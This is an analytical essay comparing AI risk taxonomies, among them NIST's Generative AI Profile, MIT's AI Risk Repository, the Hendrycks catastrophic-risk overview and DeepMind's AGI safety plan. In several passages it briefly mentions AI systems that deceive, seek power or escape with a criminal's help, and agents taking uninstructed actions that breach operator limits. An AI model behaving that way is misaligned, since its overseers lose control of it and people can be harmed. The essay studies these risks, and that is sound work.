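A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. Unlike the main framework, it lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

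The table below classifies each risk by its label where the label is clear, and otherwise by NIST's definition.

| Risk in the profile | Kind | Reason, and any doubt |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Source | Easier access to knowledge or design tools for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The harm comes only if someone uses them. |
| Confabulation | Event | A system confidently states something false. The tendency to do this is a source, but each false statement happens at a particular time. |
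| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Event | A system produces the content. Doubtful, because hateful content can be a harm in itself, and the definition includes difficulty in controlling public exposure, which is a missing control. |
| Data privacy | Consequence | NIST defines it as the impacts of leaks and misuse of personal data. Doubtful, because the label could also be a field of law. |
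| Environmental impacts | Consequence | Damage to ecosystems from the energy and other resources that AI uses. |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Source | A model works worse for some groups, or its outputs are too alike. Doubtful, because the definition extends from unrepresentative data to discrimination. |
| Human-AI configuration | Interaction | People trust a system too much or too little, or become emotionally attached to it. The problem depends on both the person and the system. |
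| Information integrity | Source | Misleading content becomes easier to produce. Doubtful, because the label is a quality that people want information to have. |
| Information security | Source | AI makes cyberattacks easier and gives attackers a new target. Doubtful, because the label is a desirable quality and also the name of a department. |
| Intellectual property | Field of law | The definition covers unauthorised copying, exposed trade secrets and plagiarism. These are events, but what they share is a legal question. |
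| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Event | A system produces the content. Doubtful, because a fake intimate image of a real person may harm them as soon as it exists. |
| Value chain and component integration | Supply-chain structure | An organisation builds on data and models from others that it cannot trace. Doubtful, because the definition includes poor vetting of suppliers, a missing control. |

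Six of the definitions begin with "eased" or "lowered", as in "eased access" or "lowered barriers". Strictly, these words describe a change in likelihood compared with a world without generative AI. On that reading, the two content entries would also be sources, but the table lists them as events because a violent or abusive image can do harm as soon as someone sees it. Weapons information is different because, as NIST points out, anyone who wanted to use it would still need expertise, materials and infrastructure.

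There is a reason to separate data privacy from intellectual property, although they look like the same kind of label. A leak of medical records hurts the patient whether or not it breaks a law. Copying a photograph may be acceptable if it counts as fair use, so it is hard to say that anything has gone wrong before answering the legal question.

NIST acknowledges the mixture, explaining that it labelled each risk by its "outcome, object, or source", so some are risks "to" something and others are risks "of" or "from" something. The list is best read as a catalogue for organisations that want to know where to look for risks. Several labels also match the jobs of existing teams, such as security, privacy and legal, as the headings in bank lists do.

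The profile also suggests grouping the risks into technical failures, misuse by people, and effects on society. The overlap remains, because data privacy appears in all three groups. Human-AI configuration appears only under misuse, even though someone who trusts a chatbot too much is not misusing it in the ordinary sense.

Suppose a bank's chatbot, which runs on another company's model, wrongly tells a customer that repaying a loan early is free. The customer believes it, repays early and has to pay a €900 fee. The false answer is a confabulation, the customer's trust in it belongs under human-AI configuration, and the bank's difficulty in tracing the error to the supplier's model belongs under value chain. This helps a team deciding what to fix, because each entry suggests a different remedy. It would mislead in a count of losses, where the single fee would appear three times. NIST recognises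 some links between entries, noting for instance that excessive trust in automated systems can make confabulation worse.

NIST limited the list to risks for which it had evidence in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The list therefore has no entry for an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

### How the profile attaches actions to risks

The profile keeps most controls out of the list of risks. It has just over 200 suggested actions, arranged under 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. Each action has a code that shows its function and subcategory, and one or more tags for the risks it addresses. For example, action MS-2.5-003, under the Measure function, is to check the sources and citations in a system's output, and it is tagged with confabulation. NIST also links every risk to the relevant characteristics of trustworthy AI. Value chain and component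 integration is linked to all seven characteristics, which suggests that it is less a single risk than a condition that affects many risks.

Tags let a manager look up what to do about a risk without including the action in the risk's name. But they don't show where an action works in the chain from cause to harm. Red-teaming before release and a review after an incident both have the information security tag, although only red-teaming could prevent that incident. A bow-tie diagram would show this difference by placing red-teaming before the incident and the review after it.

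The tags also show where the twelve risks do not quite fit the actions. An action about illegal uses has an extra tag, "Civil Rights violations", which is not among the twelve. An action to assess the safety of physical environments has the tag for dangerous, violent or hateful content, presumably because no other tag was closer. Another action is to take account of "immature safety or risk cultures" as a broad negative risk. An immature culture is a weakness in an organisation, but the action has the tags for weapons information, harmful content and information integrity.

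The number of actions listed for a risk is a poor guide to its importance. Only four are tagged as environmental, while many deal with content provenance (records of where content came from). NIST says its working group concentrated on governance, provenance, pre-release testing and incident disclosure.

### Revisions and additions in 2025 and 2026

NIST says that it is revising the main framework and that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes affect the subject matter and do not require a different structure. They could still affect whole entries, since one of the six categories under Govern is about workforce diversity.

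Other additions apply the existing structure to new settings. In April 2026, NIST announced a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, to guide operators towards specific risk management practices (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework*). In December 2025, it released a preliminary draft profile that connects AI to its separate Cybersecurity Framework (Farmer and Abutouq, *Cyber AI Profiles*). This profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and defending against hostile uses of AI (Inside Privacy, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*). NIST expects organisations to use it with both frameworks (KPMG, 2026).

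NIST's documents from late 2026 use "super intelligence" (SI) for what the agency previously called AI, and its long-standing topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). Several of the late-2026 documents concern agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, and their categories are generally more consistent than those of the 2021 draft.

The clearest example is a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It describes methods for limiting the damage separately, so everything in the classification concerns attacks, and each criterion covers a different aspect of them. NIST (2026) says the draft has a new index for attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

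*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines one type of event, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. It groups ten practices into five stages, from preparation to reporting. The document fills part of the gap in the 2024 list. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers a wider range of incidents, including attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

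NIST has also continued to work on individual risks. In the 2024 profile, it cited research in which language models gave little more help with biological attacks than a search engine, but this finding applied only to the models of the time. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI. Such a measure could show how strong a risk source is, but not how likely an attack is.

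None of these additions replaces the four functions or the twelve risks. NIST's draft on enterprise risk management, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists super intelligence alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains as disciplines whose risks an organisation should combine. These categories can overlap, as they do in banking, because a single data theft could belong to all four.

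## The MIT AI Risk Repository: 1,725 entries sorted two ways

NIST's list of twelve risks is one of 74 documents used to build the AI Risk Repository, a much larger collection maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe it as a response to confusion over terms. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. They wanted to give companies, regulators and researchers a common frame of reference. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, calls the first version "a comprehensive checklist" for noticing risks that organisations overlook.

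A checklist can still be useful if it contains duplicates and entries of different kinds. But the Repository's two taxonomies are also used to count and compare risks, which requires more consistent categories.

### Collecting the entries

In April 2024, the team searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven collections of preprints for documents about AI that mentioned risk, harm or hazard together with words such as "framework" or "taxonomy". References and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened them using software that learns from each decision and shows the most promising records first. They stopped after 7,945 records, having met conditions that included 50 irrelevant records in a row. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. People later recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, making 74 in all.

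The paper describes the fourth version of the Repository, from December 2025. *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025) records its growth from about 770 entries in August 2024 to more than 1,700. The Initiative lists no later version in its index of resources, and its public page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, still gives 74 frameworks and 24 subdomains.

Slattery and colleagues left out documents about a single industry, a single type of risk or the process of risk assessment. They also left out documents that discuss sources of risk in the abstract, but kept two with sources of risk in their titles, presumably because these name specific sources. So some of the lists they collected cover sources, others cover harms, and many, like NIST's, cover both.

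Only 12 of the 74 documents define risk. Most of the 12 combine probability and severity, but two use ISO's definition, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a British government paper defines risks as the harmful outcomes themselves. Slattery and colleagues chose a definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", and applied it to the development or deployment of AI. However, they kept each entry's original wording to avoid imposing their own interpretation, so the database preserves the documents' mixed lists.

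The 1,725 entries overlap, so they do not represent 1,725 different dangers, although the paper calls them "distinct" at one point. An entry can be a category or a subcategory, so a framework with a heading for privacy and a line under it about leaked data contributes two entries. The documents also repeat each other. Three are taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and some of their risks are nearly identical.

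### Why the authors needed two classifications

Slattery and colleagues began with a published taxonomy and changed its categories whenever entries did not fit, until the categories were stable. But some of the frameworks they had collected dealt with how, when or why a risk might arise, while others listed specific hazards and harms without exploring their causes. A specific risk such as leaked medical records often had no place in a causal framework, and the causal categories were too broad to be useful alone. The team therefore built one taxonomy for causes and another for domains, and put each entry in both where possible.

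The causal taxonomy asks three questions about each entry. "Other" covers both mixed and unclear cases.

| Question | Answers, with their share of entries |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI system 42%; human 38%; other 20% |
| Intent: is it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%; unintentional 35%; other 30% |
| Timing: when does it occur? | Before deployment 13%; after deployment 62%; other 25% |

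The domain taxonomy sorts the same entries by subject.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 19% | 77% |
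| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 78% |

Two classifications are more useful than one because a researcher can look up all the entries about privacy or only those about deliberate attacks on it. A single list of headings would not allow both. Comparing the documents also reveals gaps in coverage, as the typical document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains and only 7% of documents mention risks from interactions between AI systems.

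The causal taxonomy is narrower than its name suggests, because it does not record mechanisms such as unrepresentative data or a software bug. It started with a category called "cause", adapted from a 2016 taxonomy by Yampolskiy. The people sorting the entries found this too broad, since intent and timing also seemed to be part of the cause, so they changed it to "actor". They later changed it to "entity" after an expert objected that a tool is not an actor.

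The answers also depend on which stage of a scenario an author happened to name. At the bank with the biased loan system, "biased training data" would probably go under human, unintentional and before deployment, while "discriminatory decisions" would go under AI system, unintentional and after deployment. Both could be stages in the same series of loan refusals. Among the Repository's entries on unfair discrimination, 71% attribute the risk to an AI system and 13% to people. Many authors may have described the system's output and not the human decisions behind it, so these figures don't establish that people are rarely responsible.

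The shares also reflect which documents the team included. In the first version, according to ITPro, 51% of risks were attributed to AI systems and 34% to humans. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human share through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards. The figures seem too weak a basis for this, because they count how often authors list a risk and not how often it leads to harm. The paper makes a similar point about timing, saying that the right balance would depend on evidence about frequency and severity.

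### Entries that did not fit

Slattery and colleagues sorted 1,480 of the 1,725 entries by cause. Another 136 had too little information, and the team discarded 87 because they did not fit its definition of risk. The team does not count the other 22 separately in the paper or its supplement, but it reports that some descriptions were too broad to sort, which plausibly accounts for them. It sorted slightly more entries, 1,506, by domain.

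The entry "Governance - Regulation" was discarded because its source did not describe how regulation was itself a risk. This was sensible, since the label names a topic rather than something that could go wrong. But the domain taxonomy has a subdomain called "governance failure", defined as inadequate regulation and oversight. Inadequate regulation therefore seems to count as a risk even when an entry does not describe what would happen as a result.

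The filter also let through some desirable properties. The supplement gives "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift" as an example of an entry with unclear timing. (Distribution shift is a change in the data a system encounters.) The timing is unclear because resilience is a property people want a system to have, not an event. The team rejected "damage to political and economic institutions" as too broad, although it comes closer to naming a loss.

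### Sources, drivers and harms in the domain list

The domain list puts several kinds of entry at the same level. Five of its 24 subdomains illustrate the range.

| Subdomain | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | Driver | A race between companies or states makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. |
| Governance failure | Missing control | Regulation and oversight are inadequate. This could also be a driver, because weak regulation affects many risks at once. |
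| Lack of transparency or interpretability | Missing system property | People cannot tell how a system reached a decision. The supplement also includes companies' reluctance to share their methods, which is a choice and not a property of the system. |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Risk source | A system could help to cause mass harm if a criminal misuses it, it pursues the wrong goals or it malfunctions. |
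| Environmental harm | Consequence | Running data centres and making hardware cause emissions and use up resources. |

Competitive dynamics and governance failure both come under "socioeconomic and environmental harm", although neither is a harm. The paper describes the domains in three different ways. In the summary they classify risks by their effects, in the introduction they are "consequent harms", and in the results section they are "hazards and harms". The last description is the most accurate, but a hazard comes before a harm, so it does not fit a division into one taxonomy for causes and another for effects. It also leaves out drivers and missing controls.

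Intent is part of the causal taxonomy, but it also separates some of the domains. False information that an AI system produces accidentally goes under misinformation, while a deliberate disinformation campaign goes under malicious actors and misuse. A reader who believes a false story about a vaccine may suffer the same harm in either case. Slattery and colleagues give AI-generated disinformation as an example of a risk that spans both domains, and they put such entries in whichever subdomain seemed most relevant.

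Suppose no law requires safety tests, and a company racing its rivals releases a model without them. A criminal uses the model to write malware that shuts down a hospital, and patients die. This scenario involves four subdomains: competitive dynamics; governance failure; dangerous capabilities; and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. That is helpful in a checklist because it shows four places where somebody could intervene. But there is no separate subdomain for death or injury, so an analyst couldn't tell from the list how many entries could lead to either.

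Much of the mixture comes from how the list was built. It started from Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, which had six areas, mostly named after harms and misuse. Many of the first 100 entries the team tried to sort did not fit, so it added subdomains for races and governance failure, and a seventh domain for problems with AI systems themselves. With this method, the team can add a new category for any entry that doesn't fit, whatever kind of thing the entry names. ORX's list of bank risks, which was also built from other organisations' lists, has the same weakness.

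The team did once separate entries about behaviour from entries about capability. An early version had a single subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals, which covered both what a system does and what it can do. The team gave dangerous capabilities their own subdomain in the third round, but the sorted entries do not follow this distinction closely. The supplement classes 70% of the entries under dangerous capabilities as intentional, probably because many describe a system using an ability and not merely having it.

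### Criticism and stated limits

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which proposes a different scheme for auditors, argues that most taxonomies mix up harms, the ways they come about, and causes or interventions. Its example is a list that puts "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side. The criticism is general, but it fits MIT's domain list fairly well. For instance, the definition of "unequal performance across groups" includes biased training data, unequal outcomes and the alienation of users.

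*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) gives weaker evidence of the same problem. It compares MIT's subdomains with a taxonomy of harms drawn from Reddit comments. That taxonomy fully covers overreliance on AI but only partially covers competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities. Its closest match for competitive dynamics is a category about vendors' misleading claims and hype. People may post less about a race between companies because they experience only its results, or the subject may not interest many Reddit users.

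Slattery and colleagues are open about the Repository's limits. They say that many risks belong to more than one domain, and that they have not tested whether people outside the team can sort new risks reliably. One person sorted each entry and discussed it with the team where necessary. They also acknowledge that the database has no information on likelihood, severity or how risks interact, and that assigning a risk to either humans or AI simplifies the many cases that involve both.

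Stricter categories would also have forced the team to guess or discard more entries, because many source documents do not make clear whether "bias" means the data, the output or the loss. It might be better to keep the domains and add a field for the kind of entry, with "unclear" as an option. MIT's AI Incident Tracker already does something similar for real events, recording the type and severity of harm separately from the risk domain. This is easier for incidents because they have already happened.

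The categories matter more as people apply them to other material. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that MIT researchers have mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. Almost any law on AI arguably addresses governance failure, whereas only some address discrimination or fraud, so a high count for governance failure would be hard to interpret. The collection's existing taxonomy has separate themes for risk factors, harms and governance strategies, which should make it easier to tell a law's target from its method.

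### A separate list of controls

MIT's researchers have also built a list of mitigations, actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists 831 mitigations extracted from 13 widely discussed documents. The researchers compiled it more quickly than the Repository, without a systematic search. Nearly a quarter of the mitigations, 203, came from NIST's Generative AI Profile.

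The team considered grouping the measures by stage of risk management, by stage in a system's life, by who carries them out, by the risk they address, or by whether they act on technology or people. It combined the stage in a system's life with whether a measure acts on technology or people, and arrived at four groups with 23 subgroups.

| Group | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk committees, protection for whistleblowers |
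| Technical and security | 101 | Protection against theft of a model, content filters |
| Operational process | 295 | Red-teaming, staged release, incident response |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Published risk assessments, incident reports |

The remaining 16 measures did not fit. Some, such as "safety culture", describe a condition of an organisation rather than an action. Others were too general to place, such as applying risk controls throughout a system's life.

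The subgroup called "risk management" contains 125 measures drawn from all 13 documents, which define the term differently. Some definitions include governance, and others emphasise monitoring after release. The measures range from a formal method of hazard analysis to checks on suppliers of generative AI. An earlier report, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), warns that an organisation could claim to be practising risk management by doing almost anything that identifies or reduces a risk. It also says that the team accepted less coherence in exchange for breadth, and that the subgroup needs to be broken up.

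Part of the difficulty is that risk management is a function that selects and oversees controls. A bank's risk managers might decide to test the loan system, restrict access to it and monitor its refusals. Listing risk management next to those three measures puts the work of choosing controls in the same list as the controls themselves. The same applies to risk committees and compliance programmes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current public page, *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, includes both as examples and calls all four groups "controls".

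The six entries from the bank's original list show how far the separation goes.

| Bank's entry | Place in the domain list | Place in the mitigation list |
|---|---|---|
| Biased training data | Unfair discrimination, or unequal performance across groups | None |
| Discriminatory decisions | Unfair discrimination | None |
| Adversarial attack | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | None |
| Red-teaming | None | Testing and auditing |
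| Inadequate monitoring | Possibly governance failure | Post-deployment monitoring, as the missing measure |
| Risk committee | None | Board structure and oversight |

The second list has a place for red-teaming, so nobody needs to present it as a risk. It helps less with inadequate monitoring, which can still appear among the risks while monitoring appears among the mitigations. Controls and functions are still confused, but now in the second list. Competition also appears in both lists, since the 2025 report suggests reducing competitive pressure as one of the organisational conditions that could make AI safer.

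The main thing missing is a reliable set of links between the two lists. Of the 13 documents, seven explicitly connect their measures to risks, two do so only through their wording, and four do not. Saeri and colleagues call mapping measures to risks a critical next step. MIT has since released a prototype, the AI Risk Navigator, that connects its risks, mitigations, incidents and governance documents. Links to broad subdomains will help people find relevant measures but, like the tags in NIST's profile, they do not show whether a measure acts before or after the harm.

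## Lists of catastrophic risks that include organisations and races

Two of the 24 subdomains in MIT's domain list are "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the ways AI could devastate vast numbers of people into malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, so half of its categories cover similar subjects. The paper comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and is written for a wide audience. Each chapter mixes real disasters with invented stories and ends with suggestions for reducing the risk.

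### Four categories and their remedies

| Category | What the chapter covers | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Bioterrorism; people who deliberately release uncontrolled AI agents; propaganda; surveillance and censorship that concentrate power | Biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous models, detection of misuse, legal liability for developers |
| AI race | Autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare and automated retaliation; companies that put speed before safety; mass unemployment; competition that favours selfish AI systems | Safety regulation, records of training data, human oversight of key decisions, cyberdefence, international agreements, public control of general-purpose AI |
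| Organisational risks | Accidents, leaked or stolen models, weak safety culture, exaggerated claims about safety | Red-teaming, evidence of safety before training starts, staged release, incident plans, a chief risk officer, internal audit, information security |
| Rogue AIs | Systems that exploit badly specified goals, drift towards new goals, seek power or deceive people | Keeping AI out of the riskiest uses, an international off-switch, liability for cloud companies, research on control |

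Hendrycks and colleagues call the categories "risk sources". In their introduction, they describe the four causes, in the same order as the table, as "intentional, environmental/structural, accidental, and internal". They cite the 2016 taxonomy by Yampolskiy that MIT's researchers also drew on. Because the categories are causes, a pandemic or a war could in principle appear under any of them. Classifying by cause is reasonable for a paper about prevention, although some of the contents, such as mass unemployment, are consequences.

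The four adjectives, however, describe two different things. "Intentional" and "accidental" describe whether anyone meant to do harm, while "environmental" and "internal" describe whether the cause lies outside the AI system or within it. A disaster that follows from a race between companies is usually an accident as well, so both "environmental" and "accidental" apply to it.

The paper puts similar disasters in different chapters. The race chapter includes the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people after the company had cut back on maintenance and staff training. The organisational chapter includes the 1979 release of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory, which killed at least 66 people and which investigators blamed on a procedural failure and poor maintenance. The paper distinguishes the two cases only by whether competition led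 to the neglect.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose their two best-known organisational examples on the same basis. The space race had largely ended by January 1986, but NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws, because it had come to put the pace of launches ahead of safety. The shuttle exploded about 73 seconds after lift-off, killing everyone on board. Three months later, an ill-prepared night shift at the state-run Chernobyl nuclear power station mishandled a safety test involving the reactor's cooling system, causing explosions that contaminated large parts of Europe.

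### The stolen model

Suppose a developer postpones work on security so that it can release a model before a rival does. Criminals copy the model and use it to design a virus that kills a very large number of people.

The hurry belongs under AI race. The poor security and the theft both belong under organisational risks, because that chapter includes models that outsiders steal. The attack itself is malicious use. The remaining category, rogue AIs, doesn't apply, because the model did what the criminals asked. As with the bank's unfair refusals, anyone adding up the incidents in each category would count this attack three times.

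In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues call the four categories "proximate causes", but they probably meant the term loosely. A proximate cause is the one closest to the harm, so on a literal reading the scenario would count only as malicious use. That reading would also leave the second category almost empty, because a race is rarely the last step before a disaster.

The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap. Its chapter on connections between the risks describes a chain in which a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it. The paper's fictional stories also cross categories. The bioterrorism story in the malicious-use chapter depends on a leaked model. The story about weak safety culture ends with terrorists using an AI system to steal nuclear and biological secrets, after executives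 have twice overruled the company's chief risk officer. Either story could appear in the other chapter with few changes.

As with MIT's list, overlap matters less if the purpose is to find places to intervene, which is the purpose Hendrycks and colleagues give for their list. The stolen-model scenario points to regulation that would hold both rivals to the same standard, outside security audits, and early detection of new pathogens in wastewater. These are jobs for different people, and a list with only "malicious use" might not have prompted all of them. Some of the remedies overlap too. Legal liability appears under malicious use for developers and under rogue AIs for cloud companies, and three of the four chapters recommend some form of anomaly detection.

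### Can an organisation be a source of catastrophe?

There is a stronger objection to "organisational risks" than overlap, which is that the category names a condition that weakens controls. The argument has four premises:

1. A weak safety culture, poor security or a missing audit does not hurt anyone until something else happens, such as a theft or a dangerous action by an AI system.
2. These weaknesses affect risk by making the company less likely to prevent that event, notice it or limit the damage.
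3. Anything that affects risk only in this way is a weakness in controls and not a separate source of harm.
4. The same weakness can make thefts, accidents and losses of control more likely, so a category for it will contain scenarios that already belong elsewhere.

If all four are true, organisational risks should not be at the same level as malicious use and rogue AIs. Much of the chapter supports this conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which imperfect layers of defence cover each other's holes, and they include safety culture as a layer alongside red-teaming and information security. Many of their remedies are controls, while others, such as the chief risk officer and the internal audit team, are organisational functions.

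The second premise is the most doubtful, because organisations can cause accidents as well as fail to stop them. At Chernobyl, the staff were running a test that led to the explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues also give an example from AI. While tidying up code, researchers at OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of the reward they were using to train a model to write uplifting text. The model was then rewarded for the opposite, and overnight it produced hateful and sexually explicit text. There was no attacker, and the model had not developed a secret goal of its own.

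The best support for this reply is the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in some complex systems because nobody can foresee all the ways their parts will interact. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, adds the other half of the theory, that the systems most at risk are also tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Small failures can then combine into a disaster even if each component seems to be working as intended.

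During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, one safety measure got in the way of another. A yellow maintenance tag hung over the lights that showed the position of some valves, so the operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed. Because the tag was itself a precaution, it would be odd to describe this part of the accident as a missing control.

But Perrow's theory supports only part of the category. If accidents are normal in complex systems, complexity is their main cause, and a company with an excellent safety culture would have them too. Hendrycks and colleagues also draw on research into high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have avoided catastrophes for long periods despite running hazardous systems. They reconcile this research with Perrow's theory by advising AI companies to focus on keeping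 accidents from becoming catastrophes. But the organisation then has the same role as in the second premise, which is to limit the damage.

The examples also fall well short of Chin's definition of a catastrophe, which gives "several million fatalities" as an illustration. The anthrax release killed dozens of people and Bhopal killed thousands. These cases are good evidence that organisations cause accidents without malice, but weaker evidence that they could cause a global catastrophe that way. Hendrycks and colleagues base that larger claim on differences between AI and older technologies. Engineers understand nuclear reactors far better than AI systems, and a leaked model is easy to copy and almost impossible to recall.

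The reply therefore seems to work for accidents but not for the rest of the chapter. "Accidents" would have been a better heading, and it fits closely with the paper's introduction, which defines the category as accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations developing them. Safety culture and audits could then have gone with the remedies. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, a later textbook by Hendrycks, keeps the four categories and places specific hazards under each.

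A similar argument applies to the AI race. Competition harms nobody directly, and in the stolen-model scenario it only explains why the developer was careless. But the race chapter also describes a "flash war", in which one country's automated defences respond to a false alarm, another country's systems retaliate, and the exchange ends before anyone understands how it began. The false alarm may be an ordinary malfunction. It leads to war because both countries, afraid of falling behind, have automated retaliation. Competition is still a background condition, but the danger comes from how the two sides' systems interact, and neither of the categories "malicious use" and "rogue AIs" describes that well.

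### The International AI Safety Report

Neither organisations nor competition is a category of risk for Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is the second edition of an assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety. More than 100 experts contributed, and its purpose is to give policymakers a summary of the evidence. It has three categories of risk from general-purpose AI:

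- **Malicious use** covers scams and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** covers unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks** covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

The first category covers harm that starts with a person who means to cause it, and the second covers harm that starts with a system that does not work as it should. The third covers risks from widespread use of AI across society and the economy. (EU law instead uses "systemic risk" to mean the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) The stolen model belongs under malicious use and does not obviously fit in another category.

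Bengio and colleagues discuss competition in the chapter on risk management, as a market failure. They explain that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and that governments can face a similar choice if they expect other countries to press ahead. They treat competition as a driver, a reason companies and states do too little about risks.

Organisations appear in the same chapter, under risk management practices. Bengio and colleagues draw these practices as a cycle of identifying, analysing and reducing risks, with risk governance at the centre because it helps the other parts succeed. That describes an organisational function well. Here, the developer's postponed security work would be a failure of risk management, not another risk.

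The separation is incomplete. The chapter on risk management also covers society's reliance on a small number of AI models, where a fault in one model could affect healthcare, finance and education at once. This reliance fits the definition of a systemic risk because it results from widespread use, but it has no heading of its own in the chapter on risks. Bengio and colleagues class it as a challenge for institutions, presumably because it makes regulation harder. But a policymaker looking for things that could go wrong would probably want to find it with the other risks.

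### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, present Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They have in mind a system that does as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their four areas of risk are:

- **Misuse**, where a user tells the system to do something harmful, against the developer's wishes.
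- **Misalignment**, where the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes**, where the system causes harm without knowing it. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance.
- **Structural risks**, where harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or systems, and a change to just one of them would not have prevented it.

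Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of mitigation they need, which depends mainly on who, if anyone, has bad intentions. They say the result is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it escape would fall into two areas, and they suggest using the mitigations for both.

Grouping risks by mitigation can put a case in an unexpected category. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OpenAI's flipped reward as an organisational accident, but it would probably count as misalignment under DeepMind's definitions. Under those definitions, a system "knows" about a harm, in a broad sense, if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, which explicitly includes a faulty reward. This makes the flipped reward a weaker example of an accident without a misaligned model, although the original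 mistake was still a human one. The power grid is a better example, because an operator that never passed on its maintenance records could cause a blackout with a system that was trying to do exactly what its developer wanted.

Shah and colleagues do not give organisations their own risk area. They name "incentives, culture, etc." as the main driver of structural risks, so a weak culture is a cause in their scheme. They treat information security, such as limiting how many people can access the files that make up a model, as a mitigation for misuse. They discuss races between developers under governance, and leave both governance and structural risks outside the paper's scope. They argue that such risks often require new norms and institutions, which a single developer cannot create.

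The stolen model is therefore a case of misuse in which a security measure failed. It does not seem to be a structural risk, since better security at one company would have stopped this theft. But Shah and colleagues point out that if only one developer protects its models, an attacker can switch to a less secure model. If the criminals could have stolen the rival's model instead, one company's precautions would not have been enough, and the structural area would apply.

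The paper also uses the Challenger disaster, but as an analogy for a mistake by an AI system, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues use it to illustrate a weak organisation. Some AI systems divide a problem into parts and then combine the answers, which risks losing important context along the way. Shah and colleagues compare this risk to NASA's senior managers not taking concerns from lower down seriously enough.

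These choices of category reflect a disagreement about accidents. Shah and colleagues think that mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering has already made it extremely rare for human mistakes to do harm on that scale. Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident that AI companies will apply such engineering well, or that it will work on systems nobody fully understands. Someone who shares these doubts has a good reason to give accidents a prominent heading, whatever it is called.

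| List | Weak organisations | Competition | The stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A category of risk | A category of risk | AI race, organisational risks and malicious use |
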